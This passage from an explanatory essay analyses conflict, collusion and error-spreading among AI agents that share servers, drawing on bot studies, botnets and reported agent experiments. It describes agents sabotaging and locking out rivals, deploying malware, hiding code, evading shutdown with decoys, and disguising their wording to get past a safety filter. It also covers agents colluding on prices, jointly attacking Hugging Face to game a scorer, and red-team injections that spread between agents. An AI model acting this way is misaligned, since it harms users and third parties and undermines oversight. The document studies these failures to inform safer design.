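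In 2025, Microsoft surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools with names that also appeared on other servers, including a tool called "search" on 32 of them. If an agent connects to two servers with a "search" tool, it may not be able to specify which one it means. Some agent software avoids this by adding a label to each tool's name.

False signs of success are more relevant to contradictory changes. A tool is supposed to set an error flag if a call fails. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without the flag (59%) described an error in their text. One search tool returned only "error: job". A language model may well recognize such a message as an error, but software that relies on the flag will record a success. If the security agent tried to block a download source and the call failed without setting the flag, the agent's log could list the block as in place, and its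 deployer would have no reason to check.

That percentage probably overstates the problem in normal use. Many servers need a login that Microsoft's automated tests didn't have, so the tests may have caused some of the errors. Microsoft also examined the tools one server at a time, so its survey shows that the conditions for interference between agents are common, but not how often interference happens.

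### Reversals on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has a long record of automated programs changing the same pages, because volunteers write bots to handle routine edits. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, in which an editor undoes someone else's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of 3 times. Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years.

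Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots built to help can get into long, unproductive conflicts, probably because their owners have no formal way to coordinate. They acknowledged that bots edit far more than people do, and that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia moved these links to a central database in 2013, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that this had ended the conflict.

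In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) argued that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were not conflicts. The two researchers, both experienced Wikipedia contributors, collected reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and examined what the bots were doing.

Many of the reverts resulted from people's decisions. For example, one editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and another later removed them. Old titles forward readers to the current article, so bots had to update the forwarding pages both times. The second bot's update counts as a revert because it restored the text that the first bot had replaced, but both bots were doing the same job with the same code.

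In the largest case, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks in March 2013. It was removing old links between language editions, which the central database had made redundant. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had discussed and approved the task in advance.

In 93.9% of roughly 562,000 reverts between bots in Wikipedia articles, the reverted bot did not revert the other bot on the same page. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the edit they undid. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts were genuine conflict, and no more than 4% on their most conservative assumptions.

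Some of the genuine conflicts resemble the examples above. FrescoBot shortened links written in an unnecessarily long form, and Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematicians, kept restoring the long form. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one article in four days.

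In another case, an administrator gave one bot new instructions for sorting articles about video games but forgot to update the page that another bot relied on. The bots moved the articles back and forth until a developer noticed. Developers fixed all three problems soon after learning of them.

That record comes from a well-supervised site. A bot's owner needs approval for each task and has to answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. These rules may partly explain why conflict was rare, so the 0.5% figure is a poor guide to infrastructure without them. Disputes could still take a lot of work. When volunteers disagreed about which links Mathbot's lists should contain, the discussion lasted two months and took 17,500 words.

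The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of conflict, which it can overstate or understate. If the library's volunteers brought back an old naming rule, the modernising agent might undo 300 of another agent's edits without contradicting anyone. But the lost block on the download source would not count as a revert, because the file also gained a compiler and so never returned to an earlier version, and the bad trial copy in Lyu and colleagues' experiment involved no reversal.

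Fast, repeated reversals on the same page are a better sign of conflict. Geiger and Halfaker used them to find likely conflicts, but they still had to read the edits and the bots' descriptions of them. Those descriptions could be wrong. CyberBot II's edit summaries read "Rescuing 1 sources" while the bot was deleting parts of references.

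## How interference turns into sabotage, and how it ends

When the modernising agent saved its outdated copy of the test server's settings at 10:20, it erased the security agent's block on an unsafe download source. Suppose the security agent finds the block gone the next morning. The server's log shows which account saved the file, but not who runs it or why they made the change. An intruder would remove this kind of block, so the security agent restores its own copy of the file and stops other accounts from editing it.

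The modernising agent then finds that its new compiler is gone and that it can no longer save the file. It has better evidence of hostility than the security agent had, because accounts rarely lock a file by accident. If it breaks the lock to restore the compiler, the security agent will have equally good evidence. Neither agent set out to harm the other, but each sees the other's defence as an attack. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler warns that two agents could cause a security incident just because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

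How fast suspicion grows depends on how often an agent expects harmless neighbours to undo its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts with a 10% suspicion that an unknown account is hostile, and that a hostile account would undo its work on 90% of days. If a harmless account would do so on a fraction *h* of days, then after *n* days of reversals in a row

odds of hostility = 1/9 × (0.9/*h*)ⁿ

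An agent that sets *h* at 10% reaches 50% suspicion after one day and 90% after two. If it sets *h* at 60%, because honest missions often need the same file, its suspicion doesn't pass 50% until the sixth day.

Harmless reversals are common. When parallel agents at Anthropic tried to compile the Linux kernel, each hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The formula also treats each day's reversal as new evidence, which it often isn't. A script that restores a file every minute makes 1,440 reversals a day, all from one decision to run the script. An agent that counted each reversal separately would be sure within hours that it had an enemy.

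### Three agents, one program, three languages

Anthropic tested what happens next in an experiment published in August 2026. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent had to migrate it to Go, one to Rust and one to TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth that all of them could change. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and followed the agents for four hours.

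Agents on every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code so rivals would overlook it. Anthropic describes some of the software they deployed as self-replicating malware.

Agents that considered that the others might be innocent did not always rule out force. In one episode, an agent on Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless series of competing installations that would make the system unusable for everyone.

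Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force if an agent settled the matter by locking others out, by passivity if all but one agent refused to take any further part, and by truce if every agent agreed to a resolution, for example by standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

| Model | How the episodes ended | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all | Dozens of episodes never settled |
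| Opus 4.8 | Most settled, some by truce | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled, some by force and then a truce | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some cases after force | Mostly within two hours |

For Mythos 5, 98% means 117 or 118 of the 120 episodes. The figure describes only how the conflict ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, later reversed this and then agreed to a truce. These episodes count as truces even though they included the same sabotage as those that ended by force. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

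It attributes the older models' spirals to a failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. This would correspond to setting *h* too low in the formula above. If an agent never considers that another party may have given someone else a conflicting instruction, it can explain the interference only as hostility.

The agents that made peace usually did so in writing, leaving apologies in text files or in notes on code changes. They removed their sabotage programs, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had behaved badly by hiding a background program and said its peers had acted with integrity.

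In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict among themselves by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the best version. The agent assigned to Rust had already worked out that Rust would probably win. It called its proposal self-serving but principled, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working on Go and TypeScript lost, handed over the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

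*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that the agents ended their conflict by dropping what two of the three users had asked for. Part of that loss was unavoidable, since the backend could use only one language. But the users might not have chosen performance as the test for picking it. A company whose programmers know only TypeScript would gain little from a faster program they can't maintain. Agents that stop and ask leave this choice to the users, whereas agents that negotiate a contest make it themselves, which also raises the question of who is accountable for the result.

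### When it pays to hold back

A simple two-player model shows why a few sentences in a text file can end a fight between agents. Each agent either holds back or attacks, meaning it tries to lock the other out. The numbers are invented and represent how much each outcome is worth to the agent.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Agent attacks | 3 | 1 |

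Both agents do best if both hold back, because neither wastes effort on the fight and their deployers can sort out the conflict. But holding back alone is the worst choice. If the rival attacks with probability *q*, the agent can expect

holding back = 4(1 − *q*)

attacking = 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*

Holding back is better only if *q* is below 50%. An agent that puts *q* at 70% expects 1.2 from holding back and 1.6 from attacking, so it attacks even though it would prefer peace. If a message from the rival lowers its estimate to 30%, holding back is worth 2.8 and attacking 2.4, so the agent holds back without any change in either agent's goals.

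The message has to be credible, though. A rival that plans to attack gets 3 instead of 1 if the agent holds back, so it has a reason to send the same friendly message. Actions that would weaken an attacker, such as removing one's own sabotage program or restoring the other agent's access, are more convincing. Agents took such steps in many of the episodes that ended well.

Peace is harder to keep with more agents. Suppose that a single attacker is enough to lock out everyone who holds back, and that each rival attacks independently with probability *a*. With *m* rivals, the chance of at least one attack is

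1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ

Holding back is the better choice only if this stays below one half. With one rival, *a* can be as high as 50%. With two, as in Anthropic's experiment, the limit is 29%, and with three, as at the library, it is 21%. With ten, it is under 7%, so even mostly peaceful agents may not trust one another enough to hold back.

### An agent that values only its task

The payoffs above assume that an agent gets something from a peaceful outcome besides its own success. Now suppose it values only completing its task. In the migration experiment, its payoff would be the chance that the backend ends up in its assigned language. That chance is 1 if the agent locks out a rival that holds back, and 0 if the agent holds back and the rival locks it out. If both hold back and someone else picks the language, the chance is 0.5. If both attack, suppose each has a 0.4 chance, because a fight may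 leave no working backend.

holding back = 0.5(1 − *q*)

attacking = (1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 1 − 0.6*q*

Attacking is now better for every value of *q*. A rival's promise to hold back doesn't help even if the agent believes it completely, because a rival that is certain to hold back is the easiest to lock out. The two agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, and end up with 0.4 each when they could have had 0.5.

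In many such situations, the prospect of meeting again deters attacks. Suppose the agents face a similar conflict every week, and an attack in one week leads to mutual attacks in every later week. Holding back is then worthwhile if an agent values next week's result at least five-sixths as much as this week's. Agents with unbounded missions do keep meeting, which should favour restraint. But an agent that can lock its rival out permanently faces no retaliation, so the prospect of future conflicts no longer deters it. Preventing attacks between such agents requires removing their ability to lock each other out or penalising its use.

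The losing agents in the Mythos 5 contests do not fit this description. An agent that valued only its own migration might have agreed to a contest, but it would have gone back to fighting after it lost. Something else evidently influenced these agents too, perhaps a commitment to keeping agreements, concern for the other agents' work, or a habit from training.

However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the same model, Mythos 5, finds that it occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In some cases, measurements of the model's internal activity suggest that it represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic also investigated incidents in which Claude models operated on the real internet during security tests, and found that the models were repeatedly willing to do harm in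 the narrow pursuit of a task. Whether an agent would respond to a message may therefore depend on the situation as much as on the model.

### How far the experiment reaches

Anthropic's agents could lock one another out because they had full administrative control of the shared machine. Anthropic also deliberately gave them incompatible goals. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that such control and such goals rarely occur together in ordinary use, and treats the experiment as a stress test. The experiment can show how a conflict unfolds once it has begun, but not how often conflicts begin.

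The design of a shared system can leave much less room for force. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with separate tasks and deadlines share a single machine for running code, and an auction decides who gets it when. Outside its turn, an agent can only request another one. These agents are also rivals, but they have to compete mostly through their bids. The four agents at the library are somewhere in between. They can't touch one another's accounts on the code-hosting site, but one agent could stop another from working on the test server, where the volunteers have given them direct access.

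All the models came from one developer, and the agents in each episode were copies of the same model. This probably made a truce easier to reach, because an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the others. But similar agents can also turn hostile together. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. It is unknown how a Mythos 5 agent would fare against one that behaves like Opus 4.6. It might talk its rival into a truce, or the rival might lock it out while it is trying to make peace.

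Anthropic does say, however, that behaviour it observed in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, although it doesn't describe the case. The system card does describe one unplanned conflict. While Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, a faulty set-up sometimes put them in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, in some cases by using decoys.

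Some of these agents also wrongly concluded that a safety filter was stopping them because of certain words in their reasoning, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. Sharing a directory and a request limit was enough to cause conflict between the agents, even though their goals were compatible, since one agent's solution to a mathematics problem does not prevent another's. This is a single case involving one developer's agents, but it weakens the objection that such fights happen only when a researcher sets the agents against each other.

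### Competition in a simulated market

Some missions make other agents rivals from the start. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated test from the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Claude lied to others, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds there, as Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. It also formed illegal cartels. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's models, reports that early versions of Mythos Preview were more aggressive in the arena than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, continuing a shift testers had already noticed in Opus 4.6.

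Anthropic traced the behaviour to training on business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. It removed both from the training of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. This suggests that developers can change how their agents treat rivals, but it doesn't show which kind of training was responsible, and Opus 4.8 may differ from earlier models in other ways.

The improvement also did not fully carry over to the migration experiment, where an Opus 4.8 agent still disguised a program that kept shutting down its rivals' processes. Good behaviour in a simulated market may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model will behave on a shared server.

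Anderson thinks developers face a difficult trade-off. An agent that resists exploitation by others may hold on to its current goal more tightly, which could make it harder for people to correct, while one that defers readily to others may abandon its task and join a group in doing harm. The restraint model has a small version of this problem. An agent that always holds back gets 4 when its rival does too, but 0 against any rival that attacks, and a rival that knew it always held back could lock it out without risk.

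### Rival programs on home devices

In 2016 and 2017, automated programs with different owners fought over home routers, security cameras and video recorders on the open internet. These were older programs that followed fixed rules. Manufacturers had sold the devices with poor security, and most device owners never updated them or noticed that other programs were running on them.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, took over such devices so that its operators could flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports a peak of about 600,000 infected devices. On each device, Mirai removed competing malware and closed the entry point it had used. Its author soon published the code, and other people began running their own versions, which competed for the same devices.

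Hajime, discovered that October, spread to many of the same devices and shut Mirai out of them. Researchers found no function in it for attacking websites. Its unknown author left a message on infected devices claiming to be a "white hat" (a hacker with good intentions) who was securing them. The security company Kaspersky estimated in April 2017 that Hajime had reached around 300,000 devices.

BrickerBot went further and damaged poorly protected devices, in many cases permanently, according to a report in the same month from Radware, another security company. BrickerBot's author presented this as a way to keep attackers from using the devices, and later claimed to have disabled more than 10 million of them, a number nobody has confirmed.

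These programs were in the kind of game where a message is not enough. A device was useful to Mirai's operators only if they controlled it, and a program that left its rivals running would have lost devices to them. The programs also could not negotiate. Mirai had no function for reading Hajime's message, and few owners would have seen it on a camera or a router.

BrickerBot's author claimed to be protecting the internet, but BrickerBot did more damage to the devices than Mirai, whose operators needed them to keep working. An agent with a mission to improve security could similarly decide that users would be safer without a poorly maintained library.

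None of the three programs ended the conflict permanently. Hajime protected a device only until someone restarted it, and then the next program to find it could take it over.

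## Unplanned cooperation and the spread of errors between agents

Unlike Mirai, agents that run on language models can read almost anything they find. The four agents at the library can therefore influence one another without direct contact. Each leaves files, notes, accounts and log entries on the test server, and another agent may read them weeks later and act differently as a result, even if the agent that left them is no longer running.

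Some of this influence is useful, but it can also lead the agents to cooperate at other people's expense. Suppose the volunteers put up a public calendar where users reserve hours on the server. The cost-cutting agent and the modernising agent could learn from the calendar to avoid each other's hours, and between them book all the time, leaving none for anyone else.

A false statement may also pass from one agent to the next. The security agent wrongly records on the server that the tests for old file formats are broken. The modernising agent then skips those tests and repeats the claim in its own notes, where the data-collecting agent finds it.

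The agents may also fail together because they rely on the same source. If the library's documentation gives the wrong command for clearing temporary files, all four may run it even though none passed the error to another. Correcting the documentation would prevent further damage of this kind, but it would not remove a false claim that agents have already copied elsewhere.

Outside observers can find it hard to tell whether agents have influenced one another, because similar models often make the same choice without any contact.

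### Prices on a public board

Anthropic tested for unwanted cooperation in a laboratory using a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which firms compete on price. If the firms sell the same product and buyers choose the cheapest, competition should push the price down to cost. Three to eight agents took part, and each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents could see one another's prices only on a public listings board, but they still matched prices to the penny.

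Sellers may not need to talk to each other to keep prices high. Suppose the wholesale price is 10, buyers want 80 units a round at any price up to 15, and eight sellers all charge 15. Together they earn 400 a round, or 50 each. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 attracts all the buyers and earns 399.20 that round. If the others respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing more. It would have earned 400 over eight rounds at the high price, so undercutting pays only if the seller expects fewer than eight rounds. With three sellers, the threshold is three rounds. If rivals can match a price cut before any buyer arrives, undercutting never pays.

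Agents with unbounded missions also have no last round, in which a price cut would go unpunished.

The penny-matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed price floors. Sellers with identical costs would also end up charging the same price if they competed fiercely, because they would all drop to the wholesale price. Collusion is better measured by how far prices stay above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report for the version without private messages. The agents also ran on one developer's models, so they may have matched prices partly because they reasoned alike. The margins at German petrol stations are better evidence that pricing programs with independent owners can drift into higher prices, although those programs were much simpler.

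### A message board between isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated on a much larger scale. On 8 July, the company started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. It meant to isolate them from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal repository. OpenAI says it isolates agents in most training and evaluation, but lets them delegate work to other agents in some training samples.

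*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three researchers work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that one agent, whose task was impossible by mistake, had left a request for help in the repository. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the repository as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored.

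Once the attack had begun, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents with little computing budget left even ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

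The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared tools, but sometimes still came into conflict.

Because the messages stayed in the repository, plans could outlast the agents that made them. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), when the agent that created the board was running low on budget, it handed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were already saving notes for one another in a repository during training in May, before the July test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* recounts from a talk by OpenAI's researchers that the company later rebuilt the system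 and deleted that board, but the agents created another one and resumed.

Most of the agents that found the board had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. They were likely to join, so the 90% figure does not measure how persuasive the board was. All of them also wanted a passing score from the same scorer. The four agents at the library have different missions and much less reason to make sacrifices for one another.

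The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw a smaller case in its own security tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left accounts and other material on GitHub, which agents in later runs found and reused. It also describes an agent that used fake identities to try to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. These agents, too, were all working on the same challenge.

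### How a false statement spreads

Whether a false statement dies out or keeps spreading depends largely on how long it stays where agents can read it. Suppose *v* agents a week read a false note on a server, the note stays up for *w* weeks, and each reader copies it to another, similar server with probability *c*. On average, each note then leads to

*R* = *v* × *w* × *c*

new notes. If *R* is below 1, the claim eventually disappears, after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) notes in total. If it is above 1, the claim can keep spreading until agents run out of new places to put it.

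Suppose a note has two readers a week, each with a 10% chance of copying it. If each note is deleted after a week, *R*, the average number of copies made from each note, is 0.2, and the expected total is 1.25 notes, including the original. If notes last four weeks, *R* is 0.8 and the total is 5. If they last six weeks, *R* is 1.2 and the total has no limit in this model. On a neglected server, notes might never be deleted.

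Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes laboratory tests of this kind of spread, in which the researchers played the attacker. More than 100 agents ran on an internal platform, each on behalf of a particular person. They woke every few minutes and could post on a forum, send private messages and trade with one another.

In one test, researchers sent an agent a single message with instructions to disclose private data and forward the message. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. This used over 100 language model calls, which the people the agents worked for paid for. Each agent forwarded the message to one other agent, so *R* was 1, and the message neither multiplied nor died out. If each had forwarded it to two,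 the sixth round of forwarding alone would have sent out 64 copies.

In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, though one agent wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented evidence, such as that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that called the thread a "vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

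This is worse than the copying in the model above, where every note is the same, because the agents added details that gave later readers more apparent evidence than earlier ones. But Microsoft Research doesn't report how often such attempts failed, and the agents all ran on OpenAI models, though they acted for different people.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested a more varied group in February 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw and gave each its own machine and email access. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared a chat server. The other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had a different owner and shared a second chat server. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study looked for possible failures and did not aim to measure how often they occur.

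One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to write a "constitution" with him and keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions. Ash at first refused about half the time, but always complied after enough rewording. Ash also shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. Shapira and colleagues don't report whether Jarvis followed the rules. Sharing a link can do more damage than sharing a copy, because anyone who edits the document changes the instructions for every agent that relies on it.

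In a later case, a researcher posing as Ash's owner gave it a fabricated accusation against someone and asked it to tell as many people as possible. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking the researcher about the accusation. Another researcher tried to get an agent to publish instructions that would spread from agent to agent, but the agent recognised the attempt and refused every version.

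Most exchanges between agents in this study were between two that shared a chat server and a model. In one small incident, though, a public post by an agent named Ash seems to have misled another agent that had no connection to it. Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that it had deleted a researcher's secret at her request. The next day, acquaintances told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on its list of "arrests" for stealing the password. The post is the most likely source of this false belief, though Shapira and colleagues don't trace how the other agent arrived at it.

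Warnings can spread in the same way. A researcher asked each of the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After reading Mira's summary of its day, Doug warned that the requests were part of a pattern, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new rule in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

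On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research gives no figures for this effect, but the case suggests that a maintainer who deletes everything agents leave behind may also delete useful warnings.

### Agreement that adds no evidence

Correlated mistakes, like correlated requests to a server, make the worst day worse without changing the average. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of making a damaging mistake each day. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten make one on the same day is about 1 in 10 trillion. If they all follow one web page that is wrong on 5% of days, all ten fail together on one day in twenty. The volunteers might repair one agent's damage in an evening, but they would struggle to repair the damage from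 ten at once.

Having one agent check another's work is also less useful when both rely on the same source. If two agents each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept a given false claim only 1% of the time. If both consult the same faulty record, that rate can be as high as 10%.

A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and to have lost control of his chat and email accounts. Both correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the supposedly stolen chat account. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support, and one called it "good redundancy". If someone really had stolen the account, both agents would have been wrong for the same reason.

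Microsoft's researchers deliberately exploited this weakness with three accounts that vouched for one another. Some agents refused, including one that wrote, "a chorus is not a credential", but many accepted the accounts' story and disclosed private information.

A group can also lose information that would have corrected a mistake. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents had pointed to the worse option, while each decisive fact was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

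| | Better option won a majority |
|---|---:|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Groups of Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Groups on other Claude models | 17–36% |
| Four votes by coin flip (calculated) | 31% |

Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. The groups did about as well as coin flips or worse with every model except Mythos 5. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and either don't mention what only they know or drop it once a consensus forms.

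More distrust wouldn't necessarily help. In a separate experiment, an agent chose routes using overlapping reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The Sonnet models needed to trust the lying source less, but the agents in the group discussions needed to trust one another more, because the lone dissenter was often right. Anthropic argues that people use reputation, courts and peer review to decide whom to trust, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

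### Whether safe agents make a safe group

In all these cases, testing each agent separately could have missed the problem. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that many safety properties do not carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone. He cites a theoretical result that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or stop it, even when each agent in the group is corrigible.

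The library could have a simple version of this problem. Suppose the security agent stores its list of unrepaired flaws in a folder on the test server, which is acceptable as long as nobody publishes the folder. The data-collecting agent gathers examples of faults for a public collection and is supposed to take them only from public sources. It assumes that the folder is public and copies the list. Each agent would pass a test on its own, but together they have published a list of flaws that attackers can use.

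Anderson's main evidence is the Hugging Face attack. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same, and agents used methods that others had shared. Wijk and colleagues similarly concluded that the group reached milestones that single agents of the same ability probably couldn't have reached. Anderson suggests that contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or that the group as a whole may have behaved worse than its members.

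Anderson also points out weaknesses in this evidence. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, so the group may mainly have given them a justification for what they were doing anyway. That could also explain why there was no evidence at the time that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It was unclear how much safety training the models had received. Anderson therefore calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

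Applying these results to agents from independent deployers requires extrapolation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a developer and a test, and those in AISI's runs shared a challenge. Both groups were also doing security tests, so their readiness to attack is a poor guide to what an agent assigned to cut costs would do. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American.

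According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. It is unknown whether agents with that training would also defer to a stranger's agent running on another company's model.

Anderson distinguishes bad behaviour that spreads between agents from bad behaviour that many agents pick up from a shared environment, such as a common code repository or a popular website. The second is easier to imagine at the library, because the agents only need to read the same page and act on it, even if they have no common goal, no common developer and no interest in helping one another.

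## Limits on missions and arbitration at the shared resource

The security agent never finishes because the cybersecurity firm told it to keep finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. The firm can rewrite that instruction without asking anyone:

> Check each function in the library's current release once for flaws that an attacker could exploit with a malicious file. Spend no more than $200 and send the maintainers at most three reports. Work only in the public repository and on our own test machine. Stop on 30 November. If you find another agent's work on the same code, stop and ask us before changing anything.

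The security agent's mission is complete when it has checked each function once. This limit keeps the agent from going on to every past version of the library, but the agent will miss flaws that only a second look would reveal. The firm should also be able to verify that the agent did the checks. Agents in the AI Village had to get recipients to confirm that an act of kindness was welcome, but instead they checked that their emails had been sent. The security agent could similarly count a function as checked after barely running it, unless the firm asks for a test log.

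The budget has two parts because the agent uses two parties' resources. The $200 cap limits the firm's spending, and the three-report cap limits the volunteers' reading to about 90 minutes. In the earlier example, which counted both sides' time, the agent should also have stopped at three reports. But if the agent finds a fourth serious flaw, the volunteers won't hear about it until someone at the firm raises the limit.

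The list of permitted places keeps the firm's tests off the volunteers' server. It also stops the agent from moving on to the next library whenever it starts finding fewer flaws in this one. But the agent can't follow a flaw into another library that this one depends on.

An expiry date mainly prevents crowding. If two agents arrive each week and each leaves after two weeks, four are present on average, and they form six pairs. If none left, there would be thousands of pairs after a year. Code that the volunteers add in December will go unchecked unless the firm renews the mission, but a person then has to decide whether the mission is still worthwhile.

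The rule to stop and ask prevents fights in which agents mistake each other's work for an attack, but it is probably the most disruptive clause. If other agents change the code six times a day, an agent that stops every time will ask the firm 42 questions a week, and a rival could keep it idle by making regular edits. The firm could limit the rule to changes that undo or contradict the agent's own. That takes judgement, though, and Anthropic finds that current agents struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. The agent also has to recognise another agent's work, which is easier if agents carry identifiers.

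Some of these limits are already common. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* quotes Anthropic's description of agents that pause for human feedback when stuck, and of stopping conditions such as a maximum number of iterations. Software around the model can enforce several of the firm's limits without relying on the agent, by cutting off spending at $200, blocking connections to other sites and cancelling the agent's login on 30 November. The completion test and the rule to stop and ask depend more on how the agent interprets them.

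However, one deployer's restraint does little to reduce overload. If the security firm takes its tests off the volunteers' server, the other agents will use the freed time, just as they would use up the extra capacity of a faster server. Only a limit set at the server applies to all four agents.

### What the server can refuse

The simplest such limit is a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. Suppose the server can handle 100 test runs an hour, and each account may send 8. Ten accounts can send at most 80 an hour, and at that rate a run takes 3 minutes on average, including the wait. With twelve accounts at their limits, the average rises to 15 minutes, and with thirteen, the queue keeps growing.

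A fixed limit also wastes capacity, because an agent that has the server to itself at night still gets only 8 runs an hour. The volunteers could instead allow 80 runs an hour in total and divide them equally among the active accounts. But if the security firm opens fifty accounts and the other three deployers have one each, the firm gets 94% of the runs.

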